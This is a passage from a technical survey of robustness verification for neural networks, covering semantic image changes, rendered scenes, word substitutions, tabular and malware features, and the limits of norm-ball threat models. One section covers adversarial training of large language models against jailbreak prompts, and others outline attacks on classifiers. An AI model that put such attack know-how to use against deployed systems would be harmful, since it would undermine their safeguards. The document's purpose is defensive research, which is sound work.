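where P is a convex set of parameters and g turns the original x and a setting p into a changed image. S(x) can have any shape, but the verifier now has to bound g as well as the network. The linear front layers described earlier are the easiest case. In harder cases, g may be a curved formula, a renderer or a neural network trained on photographs.

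### Transformations as network layers

Mohapatra and colleagues build g from units that verifiers already handle. In Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, hue is an example. Let h be a pixel's hue on a scale from 0 to 6. Up to a fixed scale and constant, the pixel's red value is

1 − max(0, h − 1) + max(0, h − 2) + max(0, h − 4) − max(0, h − 5).

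This function stays at 1 for the first sixth of the colour wheel, falls to 0 during the second and rises back to 1 during the fifth. Four ReLUs reproduce it exactly, so an ordinary verifier can analyse the combined network with the hue shift as its only input.

The table gives the largest changes certified on a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 units. "Box" lets each pixel vary independently within the range that the change produces. The last column gives the smallest change for which a grid search found an error. The figures are averages over 200 images, and each certificate rules out only one randomly chosen wrong label.

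| Change | Box | Front layer | Front layer, range split into parts | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (degrees) | 1.7 | 20.8 | 58.4 | 87.4 |
| Saturation (scale 0 to 1) | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness (scale 0 to 1) | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

Rotation is much harder for this method. Each interpolation weight is zero for most angles and rises to as much as 1 in a narrow range. If the verifier bounds each weight separately with straight lines, the bounds can allow many weights to be large at the same angle, although the true weights always sum to 1. On a CIFAR-10 network, the front layer alone certified rotations of only 0.006 degrees.

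Splitting the range would help, but Mohapatra and colleagues needed about 40,000 parts to get good results. They reduce the cost by sharing work between the parts:

1. They cut the range into intervals of half a degree and each interval into 100 parts.
2. For each part, the verifier computes the range of every hidden unit.
3. For each unit, it merges the 100 ranges into one and uses the merged range to choose the straight lines that replace the ReLU. It does this once per interval instead of 100 times.

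This raised the certified rotation on the same CIFAR-10 network to 14.8 degrees, while the attack found errors at 37.5 degrees on average. On an MNIST network the two figures were much closer, at 46.2 and 51.4 degrees.

Even when the set is described by its parameters, a single run with linear bounds can succeed only if the network is correct on the whole convex hull of the images. Suppose a control t from 0 to 1 produces the two-pixel image (t, t²), and the network's margin at an image (a, b) is |a − 0.5| + |b − 0.5| − 0.1. The margin is at least 0.107 on the whole curve, but it is −0.1 at (0.5, 0.5), which lies in the hull, so a single run over the full range must fail. If the verifier splits the range at t = 0.5, neither half has (0.5, 0.5) in its hull. The best linear lower bounds on the margin are then 0.15 for the lower half and 0.067 for the upper half, so the proof succeeds.

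Some changes, such as covering part of a picture with a square or shifting the picture by whole pixels, have so few settings that a program can try them all. For these two changes, checking every setting took at most 1.36 seconds per picture.

A network can also misclassify every input produced by a set of parameters. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) collect settings that fool a network, fit a box around them and shrink the box until a verifier proves that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout. For geometric changes to CIFAR-10 pictures, this took about 20 minutes and produced regions with up to about 10⁵⁹⁹ misclassified images. An attacker who has such a region can use any setting inside it, rather than having to hit one exact angle or scale.

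### Noise in the parameters

Randomised smoothing needs only samples of g, not bounds on it. Suppose the adversary changes a picture's brightness by an unknown amount a. The defender then smooths over brightness instead of pixels, changing the brightness of each copy of the picture by a random amount with standard deviation σ.

If the adversary adds a and the defender adds r, the result is the original picture with a + r added, so the adversary can only shift the distribution of the total brightness change. The overlap argument for pixel noise then applies to this one number, whatever the shape of the image set. The earlier radius σΦ⁻¹(p) becomes a limit on |a|, where p is again the probability of the winning class. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the certified range is about ±0.23.

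The argument requires two changes of the same kind to combine into one. Contrast factors multiply, so the argument works for contrast if the noise is added to the logarithm of the factor. Clipping breaks the argument because darkening a picture can't restore detail that has already turned white. Rotations combine only approximately, since each one blurs the picture through interpolation and moves the corners out of the frame. A certificate for rotations must therefore also bound the slight difference between rotating a picture twice and rotating it once by the total angle.

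As with pixel noise, the defender can only estimate p. The standard procedure, which Dimitrov and colleagues describe, gives a correct certificate with probability at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α. Even if all n noisy copies get the same answer, the defender can conclude with confidence 1 − α only that p is at least α^(1/n). For α = 0.001 and 1,000 copies, this bound is 0.9931, and the certified brightness range with σ = 0.1 is ±0.246. With 100,000 copies, the range grows to ±0.381.

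In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) study networks that label every pixel of a picture. They consider these networks too large for deterministic verifiers. Their adversary adds fixed noise patterns to the picture, with coefficients from a box. They draw coefficients at random and apply conformal inference, a statistical method that uses a sample to bound future draws from the same distribution. For example, after 8,000 draws one can be more than 99.9% confident that at most 0.1% of future draws will score higher than any of those 8,000.

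This protects against random coefficients, but an adversary can choose theirs from the remaining 0.1%. A correct smoothing certificate, by contrast, holds for every parameter value in its range.

### Rendered scenes

If a 3D model of the scene is available, g can be a renderer, a program that computes the picture a camera would take. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) use a renderer to attack classifiers by changing the lighting or the shape of an object. They put the norm ball around these physical parameters instead of the pixels. A large change to the lighting can alter many pixels a lot and still give a realistic picture.

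The attack computes how the network's loss changes with each pixel, then uses the renderer's derivatives to find how the loss changes with each light or each corner of the object's surface mesh. In one example, new lighting made the classifier label a T-shirt as a miniskirt. In another, changing a jaguar's shape made the classifier label it as a cat from one side and as a dog from the other.

The renderer assumes matte surfaces, distant lights and no light bouncing between objects, so a ball of lighting coefficients gives a convex set of images before clipping, like the lamps of varying strength earlier. A ball of shapes generally gives a non-convex set. The attack works in both cases because it needs only gradients. Liu and colleagues also added rendered adversarial images to a classifier's training data and reported that this made the classifier more robust on real photographs.

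A proof requires bounds on every picture the renderer can produce. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes such bounds for a range of camera positions and angles. Its scenes are made of Gaussian splats, which are soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs that a program fits to photographs. The renderer projects each blob onto the picture and blends the colours by depth.

Most of these steps are continuous, and linear bounds handle them well over a small range of camera poses (a pose is a position and an orientation). Sorting the blobs by depth is harder to bound. Several blobs may each be in front at some pose, and a verifier that bounds each place in the order separately can count the same blob more than once. Li and colleagues instead check for each pair of blobs whether one hides the other. In an example with three blobs, this lowered the upper bound on one pixel's red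 value from 0.653 to 0.575, close to the highest value found by randomly sampling camera positions, 0.574.

The bounds are looser on whole scenes. For a Lego bulldozer and camera movements of up to 10 centimetres, cut into 20 parts, the program took 45 minutes to bound a picture of 80 by 80 pixels. The average gap between the upper and lower bounds on a pixel's colour was 0.85, where 1.73 means that any colour is possible. Sampling gave an average gap of 0.31. The true gap lies between these figures, because sampling can miss the most extreme positions. For an airport scene bounded in one piece, the program's average gap was 0.64 and the sampled gap was 0.07.

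A second paper with the same main title, by Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), propagates the bounds through classifiers and networks that estimate the camera's pose. According to the paper's slides, the aim is to find the camera poses for which a network is reliably correct and those for which it isn't. This is more useful than a pixel radius to someone deciding where a robot may drive.

Two papers from 2026 apply the same idea to landmarks with a known shape. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* derives its image generator from the landmark's geometry instead of training data. It builds a pose estimator with a certified limit on its error, provided the landmark is fully visible and the surroundings are uncluttered. *Perception with Guarantees* covers all six dimensions of the pose, three for position and three for orientation.

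### Sets learned from pairs of pictures

Some changes have no practical formula or 3D model, but people can photograph the same scene before and after. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, train a generative model, a conditional variational autoencoder, on such pairs. It consists of three networks:

- The encoder receives both pictures and produces a short list of numbers, called a latent code, that describes the change.
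- The decoder receives the original and a code and reconstructs the changed picture.
- The prior network receives only the original and predicts which codes are likely.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the encoder when its codes differ from the prior network's prediction. After training, only the decoder and the prior network are needed. For an original x, the prior network gives a mean μ and a scale σ for each number in the code. The perturbation set contains every picture the decoder produces from x and a code μ + σu, where u is any vector with Euclidean length at most ε. These codes form a convex set, but the decoded pictures generally don't.

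Wong and Kolter want a learned set to have two properties. The "necessary subset" property requires that, for each real pair, the set contain a picture close to the changed one. This matters for attacks and proofs because a set without it misses real changes. The "sufficient likelihood" property requires that random codes from the ball give real changes a high probability, which matters when the set supplies extra training pictures. They prove that lower training loss implies better guarantees of both, but note that real autoencoders may not reach the limit where the error disappears. Even with both properties, a few codes in the ball could produce pictures unlike any real change, and an attack may find them.

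The lighting experiment uses about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings. The network labels every pixel with a material, such as wood or metal. The table gives its accuracy as a percentage.

| Training | Real lighting changes | Attack, ε = 7.35 | Attack, ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting angle | 37.2 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| Real pictures under varied lighting | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
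| Random pictures from the learned set | 41.5 | 35.5 | 24.7 |
| Adversarial training on the learned set | 41.7 | 39.4 | 35.4 |

The network trained with one lighting angle scores 37.2% on real lighting changes and 14.9% under the strongest attack. Adversarial training raises the score under attack to 35.4%. But on real lighting changes it scores 41.7%, below the 45.2% from training on real pictures. It does better only on pictures from the generator used in its training. The scores under attack come from the attacks that were tried and don't prove robustness.

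Wong and Kolter also apply randomised smoothing to the latent code. Adding noise to the code requires the original picture, unlike changing the brightness, and a classifier in use receives only the changed picture. The certificate is therefore better suited to testing on known pictures than to protecting a deployed system.

### Hulls of example pictures

In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) object that a generative model can bias the result of verification and that users can't easily control the changes it makes. They let users supply the changed pictures instead. The perturbation set is the convex hull of these pictures and the original, so the only parameters are the blending weights.

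Luo and colleagues test this on a system that estimates the pose (position and orientation) of a parked aircraft from an overhead photograph. A network locates 23 known points on the aircraft, and a geometric calculation turns these into a pose. To use an ordinary verifier, they convert the permitted error in the pose into a permitted error for each point. The conversion relies on a linear approximation, so they include a scaling factor that can shrink the permitted errors. Without a bound on the approximation's error, the guarantee for the points is stronger than the one for the pose.

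The hull reproduces changes in brightness and contrast exactly, and small colour shifts approximately. It can also model weather, motion blur and dust on the lens. It doesn't cover movement of the object or the camera, because blending two views gives a double image.

The example pictures can come from a simulator or a generative model, so the set may still inherit that model's bias. But users can look at every example and reject the bad ones, which is impossible with a continuous range of latent codes.

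### Measuring coverage

A proof on a learned or rendered set holds only for pictures that g can produce, so anyone relying on it needs to know how close real changes come to that set.

Wong and Kolter measure this on pairs kept out of training. For each pair, they find the code in the ball whose picture is closest to the real changed one, then average the remaining errors. The average is 0.006 for lighting and 0.005 for a set of twelve common corruptions, such as fog and blur. They call these errors low. But if the errors are mean squared errors on pixel values from 0 to 1, 0.006 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.077 per value, or about 20 of 255 brightness levels. That is more than twice the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

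The radius of the ball also matters. For the corruptions, the three test radii are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the codes of real changes, so even the largest ball leaves out about a quarter of the codes. A code inside the ball may still give a picture similar to that of an excluded code.

As a harder test, Wong and Kolter held back three kinds of corruption from the generator's training. A classifier trained adversarially on the learned set was correct on 89.9% of pictures with these corruptions, compared with 85.0% for one trained directly on the twelve known corruptions and 68.1% for one with ordinary training. This suggests that training on the learned set also helps against changes that aren't in the data, though it doesn't show that the set contains the new corruptions.

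Coverage is easier to measure with a hull of examples, because finding the blend nearest to a new picture is a small convex problem. Suppose the examples for the earlier foggy two-pixel image (1 − u, 1 − u²) are the clear image (0, 0) and the dense fog (0.5, 0.75). Fog with u = 0.75 gives (0.25, 0.4375), which is 0.035 from the nearest blend. Adding this image to the examples removes the error at that density.

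For a rendered set, one would compare photographs with renderings from the same camera poses. Li and colleagues prove that their bounds contain every picture the renderer computes, but their proof does not bound the difference between a rendering and a photograph. That difference depends on how well the splats fit the scene and whether anything has moved since the scene was captured.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera of a vision-controlled machine with a model that generates a picture from the machine's state. The model's training gives more weight to the parts of the picture that matter most and includes an objective for keeping the controller's actions consistent. Small differences between real and generated pictures may not matter if the system behaves the same way. For such a system, the difference between the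 actions chosen on real and generated pictures is therefore a more relevant measure than the average pixel error, which can be low even if the controller steers the wrong way in a few states.

One can also enlarge the set to cover the measured error. If every held-out picture lies within distance δ of the set, letting the adversary add any further change of size up to δ covers them all. This adds thousands of inputs to the verifier, one for each pixel value, and loosens its bounds.

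Future pictures may still fall outside the enlarged set. If 1,000 new pairs are chosen after δ is fixed and all lie inside the set, we can be 99.9% confident that at most about 0.7% of further pairs will fall outside it. This holds only if the further pairs come from the same source as those 1,000, so pairs photographed in summer don't give this limit for pictures taken in snow.

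## Can replaced words and other discrete edits be put into a convex set?

A word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. An adversary who rewrites a sentence picks each new word from a list of substitutes, so the perturbation set is a finite list of sentences. The list grows exponentially with the length of the text. If every word in a 20-word sentence has three substitutes, there are 4²⁰ versions, or about a trillion. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted a median of 10³¹ versions per review in IMDB, a collection of film reviews that programs classify as positive or negative.

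Language models represent each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the word a position in space. The allowed substitutes for a word are then a few points, which a convex set can enclose, although most points in the set don't correspond to any word.

### One word with three substitutes

Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions. The word "good" is at (0, 0), and its substitutes "fine", "nice" and "great" are at (3, 1), (1, 2) and (4, 4). Three convex sets that contain all four points have very different areas:

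- The convex hull is a slanted quadrilateral with an area of 6.
- The smallest box lets each coordinate range from 0 to 4 and has an area of 16.
- The smallest disc centred on "good" has a radius of 5.66 and an area of about 101.

The extra area matters if it contains other words. If "dull" is at (3.5, 0.5), it lies in the box but not in the hull, so a network that is robust on the box must give "a good film" and "a dull film" the same label.

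The difference between the hull and the box is larger in real embeddings. Jia and colleagues allow up to eight substitutes per word and use embeddings of 300 numbers. A word and its substitutes are at most nine points, so their hull has at most eight dimensions and no volume in the 300-dimensional space, while the box around them usually has some.

Jia and colleagues use the box because interval bound propagation needs one. Before computing the box, they pass the embeddings through an extra trained layer, which moves them so that the substitutes fill more of the box. Without this layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of the reviews in their development set.

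Giving a word and its substitutes the same embedding would make every replacement harmless, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings, because substitutes have substitutes of their own, in long chains. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would share a single embedding, among them "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

With the box, they certified 74.2% of 1,000 IMDB reviews on a convolutional network. The strongest attack they ran left 75.0% correct, so the true robust accuracy is between the two. With ordinary training, they could certify 0.1%. On SNLI, where a program decides whether one sentence follows from another, they certified 72.7%. Certified training took two to four times as long per pass through the data and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

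### Training on the hull

*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses the hull for adversarial training. The adversary chooses a weight for each substitute, and the network receives the weighted average of the substitutes' embeddings. The softmax function turns unrestricted numbers into positive weights that sum to one by dividing each number's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. Gradient steps on the unrestricted numbers therefore always give a point in the hull, so the attack avoids the slow projection onto a hull of listed points.

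If each word's vector can move independently within the convex hull of the word and its allowed replacements, the sentence can reach exactly the points in the convex hull of all its versions. This is the smallest convex set that contains every version when the adversary may replace every word.

The table gives percentage accuracy on IMDB. Genetic and PWWS are programs that search for harmful replacements, and an LSTM is a network that processes a text word by word.

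| Training | CNN, unaltered | CNN, Genetic | CNN, PWWS | LSTM, Genetic | LSTM, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2 | 7.0 | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| ℓ2 ball | 84.5 | 36.7 | 46.2 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
| Box | 81.0 | 75.0 | 69.5 | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| Hull | 81.7 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 79.0 | 77.1 |

The hull networks are the most accurate under attack, but they differ from the box networks in more than the shape of the set. The box networks had certified training and come with proofs, while the hull networks had adversarial training and have only been tested against two attacks. The box network's accuracy under PWWS, 69.5%, is also lower than its certified accuracy of 74.2%. This is possible because Dong and colleagues let PWWS use substitutes that the certified experiment excluded after a language model judged them unnatural.

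Even inside the hull, the worst point for the network may be a blend that no text can produce. Dong and colleagues therefore penalise weights spread over many words, which pushes the adversary towards a single substitute. On the convolutional network, this penalty raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%. On most of the tests, too large a penalty made the training attack too weak. An earlier method, from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), draws random blends from a distribution that controls how close they come to a real word.

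Both the box and the hull treat a word's embedding as independent of its neighbours. They also keep the length of the text fixed, so neither covers inserted or deleted words.

### Limiting the number of replacements

Many threat models let the adversary replace only a few words. For example, the versions of a two-word sentence in which each word has one substitute can be written as pairs, with 0 for an original word and 1 for its substitute. If only one word may change, the allowed versions are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their convex hull is a triangle. The smallest box containing them is a square, which also contains (1, 1), where both words have changed.

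*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* starts from the hull of the original and all versions with one change, and calls this hull a simplex. To cover up to δ changes, it stretches the simplex away from the original by a factor of δ. With δ = 2, the corners of the triangle become (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the version (1, 1) lies halfway between the last two. The stretched simplex contains every allowed version, and its only corners are the original and one for each single replacement.

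Stretching also adds points beyond any substitute. If the adversary may change two words in a sentence that contains "good", the stretched set lets that word's embedding reach (8, 8), twice as far as "great". The embeddings that "good" can reach then cover an area of 24, which is larger than the area of the box. Stretching is useful for long sentences with few changes. With one substitute per word and one number per embedding, the stretched set for three changes is 4.5 times as large as the box for a three-word sentence, but only about a billionth as large as the box for a 20-word sentence. In this simple case, the exact hull is the part of the stretched set inside the box, as with altered pixels.

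The verifier passes every corner through the first layer and records the lowest and highest value at each unit. From there it uses ordinary intervals, so the limit on the number of changes helps only at the first layer.

The experiments used texts short enough that a program could also try every allowed version. A single sentence had up to 1,436,026 versions. The table compares accuracy under an attack with accuracy when every version must be classified correctly. SST contains sentences from film reviews, and AG News contains news items. A changed character is a typing error involving a neighbouring key.

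| Changes | Adversarial training: attack | Adversarial training: all versions | Certified training: attack | Certified training: all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, up to 3 characters | 74.9 | 25.8 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| SST, up to 3 words | 76.8 | 74.6 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| AG News, up to 2 characters | 85.5 | 81.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

For typing errors on SST, the attack overestimated the robustness of the adversarially trained network by 49 percentage points. For replaced words, the difference was small, probably because there are far fewer versions to search. Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered SST sentences from 79.8% to 74.2% for the character-based network and from 84.8% to 81.7% for the word-based one.

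### Counting changes with dynamic programming

Linear bound propagation can work with the list of substitutes directly. Its last step minimises a linear function of the embeddings, and each word contributes its own term to that function. Xu and colleagues find the minimum by dynamic programming, which builds the answer from shorter pieces of the sentence. Let m(i, j) be the lowest total for the first i words with at most j replacements. It is the smaller of two numbers:

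- m(i − 1, j) plus the contribution of the original word i
- m(i − 1, j − 1) plus the lowest contribution among the substitutes for word i

Suppose a 20-word sentence has three substitutes per word and the adversary may replace up to six words. The adversary can produce about 32 million versions, but the program only fills in a table of roughly 140 numbers. Subtracting the six largest drops, as in the formula for altered pixels, would give the same result.

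Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen note that their formula also applies to text, where a replaced word may take any embedding in the box around its substitutes. The method of Xu and colleagues allows only the substitutes, so its bound is at least as tight. Because that bound is linear, a proof that uses it still covers the whole convex hull of the substitutes.

### Certificates that use the list itself

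*SAFER* (2020) uses randomised smoothing, so it doesn't need to enclose the edits in a convex set. Instead of adding Gaussian noise, it replaces every word in each copy of the text with a random one from that word's list. If the adversary swaps a word for a substitute, the random copies change only as much as the two words' lists differ. For example, if the lists are equally long and share 90% of their words, one swap can change an answer's share of the votes by at most 10 percentage points, so an answer that leads by more than 20 points is safe. The method works for a network of any depth.

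*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that gaining some robustness with *SAFER* lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%, because its lists connect many unrelated words. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of reviews on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp, a collection of business reviews. Interval bounds gave no usable result on BERT, a deep language model, because they widen exponentially with depth.

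### Tighter bounds on a simplex

When the adversary chooses blending weights, the input set is a simplex, and a verifier can replace each ReLU with something tighter than the usual triangle. Singh, Kumar and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs*, derive the exact hull for a single unit. Let zᵢ be the unit's input when all the weight is on corner i, and let λᵢ be the weights. For the ReLU's output y, the hull is

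max(0, Σ λᵢzᵢ) ≤ y ≤ Σ λᵢ max(0, zᵢ).

The upper bound holds because the ReLU is convex, so its value at a weighted average of the corners can't exceed the same weighted average of its values at the corners.

Suppose a word has two substitutes, and the unit receives −1, 0 and 1 for the three words. For the word with input 0, the triangle allows an output of 0.5, while the new bound gives the true output, 0. The new bound equals the true output at every real word and can exceed it only at blends. With equal weights on the three words, for example, the true output is 0, the new bound is 1/3 and the triangle allows 0.5.

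The number of constraints in this description grows only linearly with the number of corners, while the exact hull of a unit over a box can need exponentially many. To use the bound in deeper layers, Singh and colleagues divide a layer's activations by their largest possible sum. The scaled activations then also lie in a simplex, provided it includes a corner at zero.

An ℓ1 ball is the convex hull of its vertices, so the method also applies to images perturbed within an ℓ1 ball. On one CIFAR-10 network with a radius of 0.5, it certified 48.0% of the images, compared with 33.6% for the triangle bounds. Both took 0.04 seconds per image.

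Their text experiment uses Food-101, which pairs photographs of dishes with recipes. The network averages the embeddings of the recipe's words, and the adversary may replace the recipe with any text of any length. The convex set describes this adversary almost exactly, because the average of a real text, though possibly a senseless one, can come as close as desired to any point in the simplex. For example, a text with one "salt" and two "sugar" gives the weights 1/3 and 2/3, and longer texts can approximate any other blend.

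On a version with ten kinds of food, the new bounds certified 42.2% of the items and the triangle bounds certified 17.9%. The network still classified 84.7% correctly under an attack, so the robustness of many items remains undecided. Singh and colleagues present this as a test of how sensitive a model can be to its text. It would make little sense as a defence, because their network that saw only photographs was correct on 87.8% of the items, compared with 86.3% for the certified network before any attack, and changes to a recipe cannot affect it.

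### Small balls around tokens

Large language models read tokens, which are words or parts of words. Adversarial training for these models usually targets jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model comply with a harmful request. Searching for such prompts during training takes a lot of computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) includes a text-based method as a baseline. The baseline's settings for a model with eight billion parameters allow 128 candidates per search step and 11 to 23 steps, or up to 2,944 candidates per training example.

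Continuous adversarial training replaces this search with a projected gradient attack on the embeddings. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the method's efficiency to the speed of that attack. The perturbation set is typically an ℓ2 ball around each token's embedding. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) trains GPT-2, a small model, using a ten-step attack and a radius of 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding norm.

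These balls are tiny compared with the distances between words. The distance between two embeddings of average length is under 10% of that length only if the angle between them is less than 5.7 degrees (a cosine similarity above 0.995). Two synonyms with a similarity of 0.6 would be about nine times the ball's radius apart, so the ball will often contain no real token except the original. Unlike the box or the hull, the ball does not over-approximate the changes an attacker can make to a text, because a rewording can replace most of the tokens and change their number, which puts it outside the ball.

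A threat model can instead let the adversary blend tokens, with weights in a simplex over the vocabulary. This set contains every real token, but also far more blends than the convex hull of a few synonyms. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls direct interpolation of tokens meaningless, which is why training methods that blend texts work on embeddings or on the network's internal states.

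Training on embeddings that don't correspond to any text still gives some protection against text attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical work on why this happens. But *MixAT* (2025) found that models trained only in the embedding space remain vulnerable to stronger text attacks. Its method first rewrites the prompt as an adversarial text, then lets the embeddings move within a small ball around that text. The training set becomes a union of balls around many prompts, which is not convex but covers more of what an attacker can write. *MixAT* reports better robustness for a given loss of usefulness, and the 2026 paper describes *MixAT*'s running time as comparable to that of purely continuous training.

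All of this evidence comes from attacks. According to *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), most certified defences for text apply to conventional models such as sentence classifiers, and there has been comparatively little work on certifying large generative models. Even a certificate for a small ball would cover very few rewordings, because almost all of them lie outside it.

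### Tables and malware

Some features in tabular records, such as loan applications, are whole numbers, and relaxing them to an interval can create errors that no real record can cause. Suppose a model's margin is |n − 2.5| − 0.3, where n is the number of late payments. The margin is at least 0.2 for every whole number, but it is −0.3 at 2.5. A complete verifier working on the interval from 2 to 3 would report a counterexample such as n = 2.5, which no customer can have. Splitting the range into "at most 2" and "at least 3" removes this error but gives the verifier more branches to check.

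Decision trees, which are common for such data, may give no new answers when the whole numbers are widened to an interval. If all their thresholds lie halfway between neighbouring whole numbers, a value of 2.7 gets the same answer as 3, so a proof for the whole numbers also covers the interval.

Categories can be treated like words. A program typically stores "employed", "self-employed" and "retired" as three numbers, one of them 1 and the others 0. The hull is a simplex that includes blends such as half employed and half retired. Singh and colleagues' bound is therefore exact at each real category for units in the first layer, as long as nothing else in the record changes.

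Features can also depend on each other through a formula. For example, a record may list debt, income and the ratio of debt to income. With a debt of 10, the ratio is 0.5 at an income of 20 and 0.2 at an income of 50. The midpoint of these two records has an income of 35 and a ratio of 0.35, but the true ratio at that income is 0.286. A front layer that computes the ratio from debt and income keeps the record consistent, though the verifier then has to bound a division.

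Malware detectors often use yes-or-no features, such as whether a program calls a certain system function. An attacker can often add a harmless call but can't remove one that the program needs. With yes written as 1 and no as 0, the possible feature lists are corners of a box in which the needed features are fixed at 1. If adding a feature never lowers the detector's malware score, these additions don't help the attacker, and no verifier is needed.

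Some logical rules have an exact convex form. "Feature p requires feature q" allows (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and their convex hull is the triangle where p ≤ q. But rules that are exact on their own can allow extra points when combined. Suppose a file can have at most one of the features p, q and r. Stating this for each pair gives p + q ≤ 1, q + r ≤ 1 and p + r ≤ 1, and each inequality is exact for its own pair. Together they allow (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where the features add up to 1.5. The exact hull requires p + q + r ≤ 1 and has volume 1/6, compared with 1/4 for the pairwise rules and 1 for the box.

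An attack on the looser set may stop at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where the detector fails. Rounding the features up gives a file that breaks all three rules. Rounding them down gives a file with none of the features, which the detector may classify correctly.

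## Does robustness on a convex set amount to the robustness that matters?

As Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate shows that a model's answer is stable on the perturbation set S(x), not that it is correct. Researchers therefore usually count only the test inputs that the model labels correctly. Even then, the proof's usefulness depends on the set. An ideal set would contain every input the attacker could submit and no others, and the correct answer would be the same for all of them. Real sets often fall short of this, and for some systems researchers haven't agreed on a set.

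### Attackers who ignore the set

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules. The attacker receives a random input from the data and may add a change whose ℓp norm stays below a limit. The nearest real-world reason for such a limit is that nobody must notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service where an attacker would need this, and found no compelling example. The attackers they describe face other constraints:

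- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but the viewers will put up with cropping or a re-filmed screen.
- A banned visitor who wants to get past a face-recognition camera can wear any disguise that doesn't make the guards suspicious.
- A spammer can write any email that delivers the advertisement.
- A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything at all.

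Papers often justify norm balls with the example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They doubt that anyone should want a classifier that resists invisible changes but does worse on ordinary signs.

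The standard rules also give the attacker a random starting point, which affects how to read a robustness figure. If a model is robust at 90% of test inputs, an attacker who can try 20 independent starting points has an 88% chance of finding at least one where the model isn't robust.

One argument for stating a set is that other researchers can then test defences against it. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) compare models using AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks, and invite outsiders to submit attacks tailored to a particular defence. Such tests matter because defenders often overestimate how robust their own models are. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported. Researchers can also extend a set that is too small, for example by adding a second norm or a range of rotations.

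### Corruptions and unforeseen attacks

A proof of robustness on a norm ball doesn't cover inputs outside the ball, and many harmless changes move an input far outside it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of rose hips with added noise, motion blur or altered saturation. Each version changes at least one colour value by 240 of 255 levels, thirty times the usual CIFAR-10 radius, and still clearly shows rose hips.

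Experiments are therefore needed to test whether robustness carries over to such changes. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tried four new attacks on ImageNet classifiers and found that the defences of the time gave little protection against attacks not used in training. The more recent drop in robustness from ℓ∞ attacks to the worst of several norms, described earlier, also suggests that robustness to one kind of attack doesn't fully carry over to others.

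Conversely, a model can be robust to corruptions but not to attacks. *REVAL* (2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures. All of them performed well on corrupted images, but their performance fell under adversarial changes, by 41.1% for InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B. The attack was computed on a different model, so a direct attack might have done more damage. Misleading text placed in the picture badly affected many of the models, but InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B was fairly resistant to it.

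*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compares adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 corruptions at five strengths to the CIFAR-10 test images. The paper's own training method gave the highest accuracy at every strength, so adversarially trained models can differ in how they handle corruptions. The results don't show whether adversarial training itself helps, because every model compared was adversarially trained.

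None of these results justifies treating a robustness figure for a norm ball as evidence about robustness to fog or blur. Supporting a claim about fog requires defining a set of foggy images or testing the model on them. Tests also have limits, because, as Muthukumar and colleagues note, training on one collection of corruptions can make a model good at handling only those corruptions.

### When the correct label changes inside the set

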